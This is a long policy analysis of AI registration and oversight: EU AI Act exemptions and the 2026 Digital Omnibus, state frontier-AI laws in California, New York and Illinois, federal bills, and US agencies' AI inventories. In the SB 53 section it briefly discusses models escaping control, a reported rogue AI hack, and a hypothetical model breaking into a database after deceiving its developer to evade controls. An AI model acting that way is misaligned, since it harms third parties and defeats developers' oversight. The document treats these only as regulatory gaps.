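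A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the model stays in the category unless the Commission agrees. Harbour's own conclusion about Shortlist, by contrast, stands until an authority challenges it. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified it about, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. This is practical because very few companies train such models, and their launches make the news. Officials are unlikely to learn about a small company's recruitment software that way.

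The two-week period can start before a model is finished, since a developer may know from its training plan that the model will pass 10^25 operations. The Commission could therefore hear of the model earlier than under McKernon and colleagues' proposal, in which notification comes only with public deployment. However, the Act doesn't apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer that planned to keep a model internal might argue that it didn't have to notify the Commission.

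The notification can be short, because it only has to include the information that shows the model meets the condition. Developers keep fuller technical documentation, including the number of parameters and the computing used. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request it.

### The attempt to delete the entry for exempt systems

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would have delayed the high-risk rules and deleted Article 49(2). Harbour would still have had to write its assessment of Shortlist, but not to register an exempt version in the database.

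Industry largely welcomed the deletion, according to *A view from Brussels*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. One reasonable argument for it is that a program that copies names into a form does little harm, and a database full of such programs could make the dangerous ones harder to find. But the only evidence that a program is harmless is the word of the company that benefits from the exemption.

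The EU's data protection authorities objected. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. In February, 60 civil society organisations, independent public authorities and individuals sent a joint letter to EU lawmakers. EDRi, a digital rights network that signed the letter, set out the signatories' reasons in *AI Omnibus* (2026). It argued that the deletion would turn the Act into a form of self-regulation and that authorities would struggle to identify risky systems without the entries. It also cited the Commission's own estimate that a company would save about €100 by not registering.

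On that estimate, even 10,000 companies would save only €1 million in total. The figure of €100 per company is a fairly good measure of the burden on honest providers, but it probably understates what dishonest ones stood to gain. A public entry invites officials, journalists and competitors to question the classification. Without one, a provider could wrongly claim the exemption with little chance that anyone would notice, and avoid the much larger cost of the high-risk duties, such as risk management, testing and detailed documentation.

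The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep the entry, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that Parliament and the Council confirmed it in their final deal. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text. The regulation's recitals call registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but also say the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate.

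### What the shorter entry leaves out

The lawmakers simplified the entry for exempt systems by removing two of the nine items that Annex VIII had required. The amending text on EUR-Lex deletes point 7, a short summary of why the provider considered its system exempt, and point 9, the list of member states where the system was available.

| What an official wants to know about an exempt system | 2024 Act | 2026 Act | If the Commission's deletion had passed |
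|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides it, and what it is called | In the entry | In the entry | Only from another source |
| What it is for | In the entry | In the entry | From advertising, or from the provider |
| Which of the four conditions the provider relies on | In the entry | In the entry | In the assessment, on request |
| Why the provider thinks the condition applies | Summary in the entry, full assessment on request | In the assessment, on request | In the assessment, on request |
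| Which countries it is sold in | In the entry | From the provider | From the provider |
| Whether it is still on the market | In the entry | In the entry | From the provider |

Even after a deletion, an authority that already knew about Shortlist could have done most of its work. It could have demanded Harbour's assessment, compared it with the product and reclassified the program if the assessment was wrong. But it would first have had to learn about Shortlist from another source, perhaps a rejected applicant, a competitor, an advertisement or an employer's records. It could also have written to every software company it suspected of selling recruitment tools, but it could not have known how many it had missed.

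An official can search the entries for recruitment tools and compare what their providers claim. If Harbour calls Shortlist exempt while four competitors have registered very similar programs as high-risk, the official has good reason to ask Harbour for its assessment. The official can also see whether an unusually large share of providers rely on the same condition, which might mean that the guidelines are too loose or that companies are stretching them.

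The loss of the summary matters most to people outside government. Under the 2024 text, Harbour might have written that Shortlist "groups applications by vacancy and does not compare candidates". A journalist could have compared that sentence with an advertisement promising to find the best candidates in seconds. Under the 2026 amendment, Harbour would state only that Shortlist performs a preparatory task, and the journalist has no right under Article 6 to see the full assessment. Outsiders caught switched outcomes in drug trials through similar comparisons. The amendment makes such checks harder in order to spare providers from submitting a few sentences that they must write for their own files anyway.

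Removing the list of countries mainly affects national authorities. An official in Estonia can see that Shortlist exists but not whether anyone sells it in Estonia, so she may waste time on programs that never reached her country or assume that another authority is dealing with them. Entries for high-risk systems still list the countries.

In the secure section, the entry for an exempt system doesn't even include the condition for the exemption. Officials who can open the entry will learn that, say, a border control program exists and that its provider considers it exempt, but they will have to ask why.

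### Overruling the provider

Article 80 lets a national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale, overrule a provider's claim to the exemption. If the authority has sufficient reason to think a system is high-risk, it evaluates the classification against Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds that Shortlist is high-risk, it orders Harbour to meet the high-risk requirements by a deadline. If recruiters in other member states also use the program, the authority informs the Commission and the other countries, and Harbour must correct it throughout the EU. Under the same article, authorities are to take the database into account when they choose what to check, which is the clearest link in the Act between registration and enforcement.

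The authority can fine Harbour if it misses the deadline, or if it misclassified Shortlist to avoid the high-risk requirements. An honest mistake that Harbour corrects in time would not bring a fine under Article 80. This is fair to small companies that misread a difficult article, but to punish the original misclassification, the authority has to show that Harbour intended to avoid the requirements. Harbour's written assessment could help show this. If Harbour wrote that Shortlist doesn't score applicants, but the program has a scoring function, Harbour will find it hard to claim that it misunderstood the law.

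The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk requirements is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*. For small companies the maximum is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger companies, which EU law calls small mid-caps. If Harbour has a turnover of €10 million, its maximum fine is €300,000.

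The penalty for failing to register an exempt system is less certain. The Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million for a list of breaches that includes failing to register a high-risk system, but the list doesn't appear to include the separate duty in Article 49(2). In most cases the penalty would then depend on national law, which could vary across 27 countries. A provider in a lenient country might risk little by leaving an exempt system out, even though officials would learn of the exemption through that entry.

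The amendments are stricter for some of the largest companies. They make the AI Office solely responsible for supervising most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If a leading AI laboratory sold a CV sorter built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it. The Office could inspect the company's premises, demand access to the system and fine the company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including the duty to register. It could also impose daily payments of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover until the company complied. A national authority that suspects such a company of a breach can ask the AI Office to step in, and the Office must answer within four months.

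National authorities would remain responsible for Shortlist if Harbour built it on another company's model. They would also remain responsible for most small recruitment tools, which officials are least likely to know about without the database.

### A duty to register before the database exists

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reasons given in the recitals are late technical standards and delays in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

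The new dates cover the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 49 comes later in the same chapter, so the amendments did not change its date. In the Euractiv report *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, Henning (2026) pointed out that companies might therefore still have had to register by 2 August 2026. Henning also reported that the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027.

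Article 49 of the AI Act probably doesn't require anyone to register yet. It applies to systems that are high-risk or exempt under Article 6, and the relevant parts of Article 6 don't apply until December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration documentation requirement and legacy system grace period* gives the same date for the duty to document an exemption. Lawmakers could have made this clear by adding Article 49 to the list of postponed provisions. The uncertainty makes little practical difference for now, since companies have no database to register in.

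The database will also start with a large gap, because under Article 111 the rules won't cover a high-risk system already on the market when they begin to apply unless its design changes significantly. If Harbour sells its first copy of a scoring version of Shortlist in November 2027, it can still sell the same design in 2029 without registering it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but recruitment tools for private employers have no such deadline. An exempt tool already on sale probably doesn't have to be registered either, because the duty to register it arises before it goes on the market.

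Harbour therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and to describe later changes as minor. Most software changes so often that many providers will eventually have to register, but they will be the first to judge whether a change is significant. Suppose recruiters can choose from 200 scoring tools at the end of 2028, and only 30 are new or significantly changed. If every provider obeys the law, the database will list 30. An official who treats that as the total will underestimate the market, and any incident rate based on it will be far too high.

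Enforcement is further along for large models. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Act also requires the Commission to publish and maintain an up-to-date list of the models with systemic risk. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published one. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has notified the Commission of a model.

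## Can US frontier AI laws be enforced without a registry?

The United States has no national registry of AI models. Three states have instead passed laws that require developers of the largest models to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. From January 2027, two of those states will also list the companies, though not their models.

### The federal reporting duty of 2023

The federal government once had its own reporting rule for AI companies. President Joe Biden created it in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report how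 they protected the model, who held its parameters and the results of their safety tests.

The order also required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, which gave officials a second way to find developers. If a company reported such a cluster but no training run, officials could ask what it was for.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. The rule was unfinished when President Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025. The federal government does not currently regulate the development of frontier models, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a guide from the think tank Third Way.

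### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Covered developers must post a transparency report on their websites when they release a new frontier model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion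 in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escapes control.

Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they assess and reduce such risks, protect unreleased models and respond to incidents. The law doesn't say what precautions a framework must contain, but a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty.

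Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any risk assessments of models they use internally, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

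The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

### How the Attorney General could find an unlisted developer

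SB 53 doesn't require developers to register, so the Attorney General has to work out which companies it covers. This is easy for the best-known laboratories, which publish frameworks and describe themselves as frontier developers, but much harder for a company near one of the thresholds.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. Suppose a company releases a model with 400 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, and posts no transparency report. The model's training passed 10^26 operations if it used more than about 42 trillion tokens, but the company doesn't have to disclose how many it used. Fine-tuning after the main training run also counts towards the total, and an outsider would struggle to estimate that too.

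An official who finds no report on a company's website can't tell whether the company broke the law or isn't covered by it. Researchers who studied New York City's employers had the same problem, known as null compliance. A transparency report may not settle whether the law covers a model either, because the report doesn't have to state the training compute, the number of parameters or the amount of data. If the company is private, its revenue may also be secret. The Attorney General can demand records in an investigation, but first needs a reason to suspect the company.

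An employee could give authorities a reason to investigate. SB 53 protects "covered employees" who report dangers or violations, and they can recover legal fees if they sue over retaliation and win, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains. But the term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), and the Assembly committee notes that the amendments removed contractors.

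An engineer who runs the training cluster probably knows the compute total better than anyone but may not be a covered employee. California's general employment law would still offer some protection, because it bars retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. The narrower definition of "covered employee" matters more when an employee wants to report a danger that may not be illegal.

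The law does recognise the problem of identifying developers. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other factors, the "external verifiability" of whether the law covers a person or model, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). But the department can only advise the Legislature, and lawmakers removed an earlier provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation.

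As of early December 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53. Companies may be complying, or violations may be going unnoticed. The law's definitions also exclude some events that many people would expect it to cover. For example, SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

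Under the law, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Suppose a model breaks into another company's database, hurts nobody and does far less than $1 billion in damage. Its developer would probably have to report the break-in only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Without such deception, a registry wouldn't help, because the developer would have no duty to report the break-in even if officials knew all about the model.

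Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

### New York and Illinois list companies

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act use the same two thresholds as SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York law on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed on 6 July, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

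| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Statement filed with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Public list of companies that have filed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

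The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current "disclosure statement" filed with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has almost identical wording, but developers file the statement with the state's emergency management agency. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) fairly calls New York's new duties "registration requirements", with the company as the unit of registration.

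A statement must give the developer's trading names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. Neither law lists models among the required items. However, both say the statement must contain all the information the state office requires, so either office might be able to ask for each model's name, training compute and release date. A developer might object that the legislature meant its list to be complete. If the offices won that argument, they could turn their lists of companies into basic model registries by changing a form.

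Illinois must publish the names of the companies that file. New York will too, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, a summary of the bill. These lists could help California, because a company that files in Illinois has in effect declared that it exceeds both of California's thresholds. If a listed company has no framework on its website, the staff of California Attorney General Rob Bonta would know to contact it.

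A company that doesn't file in Illinois faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 a year, or at most about 0.07 per cent of the revenue of a company large enough to be required to file. The Attorney General might also seek the larger penalty for failing to transmit a required document. The daily penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the law never defines. A court would probably read it as a large developer's frontier model, but a company that didn't want to file could dispute that reading.

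Companies that file have a small reason to report rivals that don't. Both states divide the cost of running the scheme among the large developers, so each company that doesn't file leaves the others paying more.

Smaller frontier developers don't have to file. A start-up with billions in investment could train a frontier model years before its revenue reached $500 million. It would have to publish a transparency report and disclose incidents, but it wouldn't appear on either state's list. The main penalty sections in New York and Illinois apply only to large developers, so the start-up could ignore both duties without risking the $1 million penalty.

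### Duties that outsiders can check

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the idea behind SB 53, which is to trust companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. One of its 13 authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped propose a national registry in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, a developer that supported SB 53. According to the report, one of the first choices California has to make is which companies the law should cover.

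The amount that anyone can verify varies greatly from duty to duty.

| Duty | What can be checked from outside | What depends on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| File a statement (New York and Illinois) | Whether the company is on the list | Whether an unlisted company exceeds both thresholds |
| Publish a framework | Whether it exists and covers the required subjects | Whether staff follow it |
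| Publish a transparency report | Whether it appeared by the release date | The model's compute and the results of internal tests |
| Report incidents | Incidents that victims or journalists notice | Incidents known only to staff |
| Summarise risks from internal use | Nothing; only officials know whether a summary arrived | Whether it is complete and accurate |

Officials can enforce the publication duties with a list of companies by checking each company's website. They can also compare a company's framework with what it does in public. For example, a company might promise outside testing before every release and then report that no outsider took part. But most of what a company promises in its framework happens internally. Because the company writes the framework, it can also protect itself by making promises too vague for anyone to prove it broke them.

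Incident reports are especially hard to check. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that anonymizes and combines the reports, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Outsiders therefore won't be able to tell if a particular company reported nothing. Officials will, but they won't know whether the company had no incidents or hid them.

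The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, nevertheless argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Published commitments give the state something to enforce even without an agreed safety standard. They are much more useful if someone other than the developer can inspect the company.

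From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its framework and related disclosures. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the requirements. This should make it harder for a company to publish a framework and then ignore it.

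The audit has limits too. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details from the report, even in the copy officials request. The audit need not cover the act's section on incident reports. An auditor also can't help find an undeclared developer, because only companies that accept that the law covers them will hire one. A California bill, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

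### Federal bills and the administration's approvals

As of December 2026, Congress has three major frontier AI proposals before it, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

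The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original version in July with support from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill. Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally backed it.

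Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it a licensing law. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations for the checks.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before companies released them or used them internally, which no state law requires. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a company increased its models' capabilities or the resources used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three proposals.

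The comparison describes approval and inspection powers but no separate registry. The MONITOR Act would produce a partial list anyway, because every application for approval would name a developer and a model. Officials could then recognise an unapproved model once it was on sale, but they would have to show that it was advanced enough to need approval.

The SAFE AI Act would depend less on registry entries for each model, since an evaluator with good access could see training runs and test results directly. The government would mainly need to know which companies to send evaluators to. There are few at the frontier, but a company the government didn't know about would have no evaluator. To enforce a limit on growth, the government would also need a reliable record of each company's earlier models and the resources that went into them. If the companies supplied that record, an evaluator would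 have to check it against their computing logs.

The Trump administration already operates something close to the MONITOR Act's approval system, according to Hashim and colleagues. A White House task force, the SI Force, has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Congress has not written either requirement into a frontier AI law, so a later administration might drop them as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's reporting duty.

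A statute would be harder to undo, but it could take a long time to have much effect. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. Even if the act became law in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028. By then, the lists in New York and Illinois would have been running for a year and a half.

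## What do governments' lists of their own AI leave out?

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of the AI they use under a 2020 executive order and a later law, the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' management, writes the inventory questions and combines agencies' answers in one public file. Each entry covers one use of AI, so Thomson Reuters CLEAR, a commercial records search product, has separate entries for two Justice Department bureaus.

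*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the files OMB published for 2023, 2024 and 2025 to track how entries change over time. A palimpsest is a manuscript that someone has scraped and written over, and each new file likewise replaces the last. The number of entries grew from 710 to 2,133 and then to 3,611, while the form went from 10 columns to 62 and then down to 36.

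### Matching entries without a common number

The team first had to match systems across the files. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, the other two used different formats for theirs, and 704 entries in the 2025 file had no number. Agencies also renamed their systems.

Das and colleagues first paired entries from the same agency that had identical titles, or long titles that started the same way. A program then scored the remaining pairs for similarity, with 72 per cent of the weight on the title, 20 per cent on the description and 8 per cent on the bureau. Das checked the 186 most promising pairs for 2024 and 2025 by hand and accepted 170. For example, he accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" as an earlier name for "Taxpayer 90", but rejected a match between a climate change tool and an asset assessment tool at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

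This produced 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025, or 62 per cent of the 2024 entries. Agencies may have abandoned some of the other 38 per cent, but they may also have merged uses, split them or renamed them beyond recognition. The team could follow only 150 uses through all three years.

### Uses that left the strictest class

An agency decides for itself how serious each use is, much as companies do under the EU's AI Act. In 2024 the strictest classes were "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". In 2025 OMB merged them into "high-impact", which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB also presumes that certain types of use are high-impact. An agency that disagrees can label a use "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact" and must explain why.

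| Class in 2024 | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact, but not | Not high-impact | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both (272 uses) | 228 | 16 | 28 | 0 |
| Neither (1,045 uses) | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |

Of the 272 uses in the strictest classes in 2024, 44 (about one in six) were no longer in the strictest class a year later, so their agencies didn't have to answer the 2025 questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals. Some of the 44 might have been exempt anyway, because those questions applied only to high-impact uses already in operation. But 13 of the 16 that moved to the "presumed" class were in operation in both years and were exempt only because they had been reclassified.

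Agencies moved the other 28 uses directly to "not high-impact" and gave no reason for 18 of them. OMB's rules required an explanation when an agency rebutted the presumption, but not when it moved a use from the strictest class to the most lenient.

Even the required explanations often revealed little. Das and colleagues found only 69 different texts among the 109 justifications that agencies gave for entries in the "presumed" class. The Justice Department used the same sentence, which only restated OMB's definition, for all 32 of its entries. Other agencies pointed out that a person reviews the output or that travellers can decline to use the tool. The Energy Department put off the decision for several entries because the systems were still in development.

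### One Justice Department tool over two years

One of those 32 entries is for LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial service for searching records about people and businesses. The Justice Department called it rights-impacting in 2024 and moved it to the "presumed" class in 2025. The department described Accurint's outputs in the same words both times.

| Question | 2024, rights-impacting | 2025, if high-impact and in operation | 2025, in Accurint's new class |
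|---|---|---|---|
| Has the agency assessed its impact? | Required | Required | Not required |
| Has the agency tested it? | Required | Required | Not required |
| What harm could it do? | Required | Required | Not required |
| Has anyone independent reviewed it? | Required | Required | Not required |
| Does the agency monitor it? | Required | Required | Not required |
| Can people appeal? | Required | Required | Not required |
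| Can it act without a person? | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
| Do people know that the agency is using AI? | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
| Has the agency looked for unequal results between groups? | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
| Are its operators trained? | Not on the form | Required | Not required |
| Why is it not high-impact? | Not on the form | Not required | Required |

OMB dropped three of these questions for every agency, so readers can't infer anything about Accurint from their absence. The first six stayed on the form, but the Justice Department no longer had to answer them because it had reclassified Accurint.

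The department had left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024, so readers lost no answer when the department no longer had to give one in 2025. But in 2024 an official could see that a required answer was missing and ask for it. In 2025 the missing answer no longer looked like an omission.

The reclassification may still have been right. An Accurint search is probably not a principal basis for any decision if an investigator uses it to find an address and then confirms the address elsewhere, but it probably is if agents act on the result without checking it. The department's standard sentence doesn't describe how its staff use the tool. New York's hiring law had a similar weakness, because outsiders couldn't see how much weight an employer gave to a score.

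DHS has relied on the same kind of argument. It put ELITE, a Palantir tool, in the "presumed" class because "its outputs are limited to normalized address data", according to the government technology news site FedScoop. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) writes that immigration agents use the tool to map potential deportation targets in an area, and argues that human review is a poor reason for a lower classification. Das and colleagues add that software which ranks or flags cases affects people before any official reads their files, because it determines who gets a quick decision and who gets closer scrutiny. Agencies classified almost half of such tools as high-impact, but not the rest, on the grounds that a person makes the final decision.

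### Did agencies reclassify uses to avoid the questions?

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to test and assess their high-impact uses, train the operators and set up appeals, or else stop using the systems. Agencies had a motive to reclassify uses because doing so avoided all that work.

Some agencies reclassified uses around the deadline, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Energy Department removed two Microsoft Copilot products from the high-impact class, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed a records management system. The original classifications may have been wrong, although the timing of the changes looks convenient. A general office assistant, for example, is unlikely to be the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

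The figures from Das and colleagues don't prove evasion either. OMB had changed the categories between the two years, so officials had to reconsider every use. They classified some uses more strictly than before, including 13 that had been in neither of the strict classes in 2024. Leaving out the 18 reasons broke no rule. A sentence repeated 32 times suggests somebody made one decision for a whole group of tools, which is careless but not necessarily dishonest.

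Some inconsistencies look more like confusion than strategy. The Justice Department listed PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, twice in 2025. The Office of Justice Programs called it high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not. If the department had been trying to hide PATTERN from scrutiny, it probably would not have left the high-impact entry in place. Das and colleagues worked only from public documents, and proving intent would require internal records or interviews with the officials involved.

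Central guidance can also take many uses out of the stricter category at once. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably doesn't need the stricter risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). An agency can follow this advice in good faith, and its entry will still contain less about a tool that could affect thousands of applicants.

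### Late answers and lost answers

Das and colleagues found missing answers even among uses that stayed in the strictest class, high-impact. In the 2025 file, 102 of the high-impact uses in operation (44.9 per cent) had no answer to the question about potential impacts. The Department of Veterans Affairs was responsible for 94 of the 102.

Most of those answers were probably late. After the April deadline, FedScoop found that Veterans Affairs had completed the risk questions for 90 high-impact uses and had moved another four out of operation or back into development. These add up to 94, the same as the number of blanks. If they are the same uses, only 8 of the remaining 223 or so (less than 4 per cent) lacked an answer. OMB's combined file doesn't show whether a missing answer is late or one that an agency never intends to give.

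Some fields in these inventories are blank for legitimate reasons. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that 63 per cent of the Department of Homeland Security's 2024 entries didn't indicate whether the system used personal information, but most of those projects were new or retired.

Even a completed field may contain little information. In many of its entries, the Justice Department answered every question about safeguards with the same general reference to its governance practices. Only 18.1 per cent of high-impact uses were reported to have established training for their operators.

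Agencies also left blank some fields that they had previously answered well. Veterans Affairs uses its Care Assessment Needs Score to estimate patients' risk of hospital admission or death. In 2024 the score's entry listed the medical data behind it and disclosed that the model used race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 the department left those fields empty, although nothing suggests that the score had changed.

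These gains and losses came largely from two departments. Das and colleagues looked at four questions that agencies had to answer in both years. The Justice Department supplied 89 per cent of the new answers, mostly because it had left so many fields blank in 2024, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84 per cent of the lost ones. The totals therefore mostly reflect how these two departments filled in the form, rather than a trend across government.

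Agencies now report little about the most widely used AI products. In 2025 OMB moved common commercial AI to a separate file, where agencies list the tasks they use it for. Of 45 agencies, 37 named Microsoft Copilot there, but they didn't have to describe the data involved or who checks the output.

### Corrections and withdrawals

DHS published its 2025 inventory in January 2026 and missed the April deadline for updating it. When it posted a new version in July, reporters and campaigners compared the two. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes the main changes.

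| Use | Change in July 2026 | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | No longer high-impact; earlier answers about risk erased | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database | No longer high-impact | It helps staff search visa data and is not a principal basis for decisions |
| Answer Engine, an airport security screening tool | Now high-impact; answers about risk added | None |
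| License Plate Capture and Analysis | From operation back to pilot; answers about safeguards erased | None |
| AskTSA, an assistant for customer service staff | Entry deleted | None |
| Hurricane Score | Retired | None |
| AI-assisted résumé screening | Retired | None |

Hurricane Score was the most controversial of these systems. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used it since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely a person was to abscond while their immigration case was pending. The 2024 entry described a risk of bias and a process for contesting the result. According to Das and colleagues, the 2025 entry no longer mentioned bias and said the law did not allow an appeal. ICE then retired the tool.

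The entries gave critics something specific to object to, but the public record doesn't show whether criticism led ICE to retire Hurricane Score. One researcher suggested to FedScoop that the tool may not have worked well. ICE retired its résumé screener within months of introducing it. The 2025 entry had stated only that an assessment would identify potential impacts later.

There is stronger evidence that OMB's deadline stopped some systems. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that didn't meet the federal standards, and NASA had removed uses that fell short. In these cases the inventory was part of a rule with a deadline and a consequence, although the agencies themselves decided which uses failed.

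Reporters can also check what officials tell them against the entries. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its entry showed that the monitoring procedures were unfinished and the independent review incomplete. A State Department spokesperson said the department had decommissioned none of its AI uses, but its inventory listed a high-impact use as retired.

Auditors have also had some influence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, recommended that DHS check that its entries were accurate, and the department agreed. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses. In September 2026 its inspector general told it to classify high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

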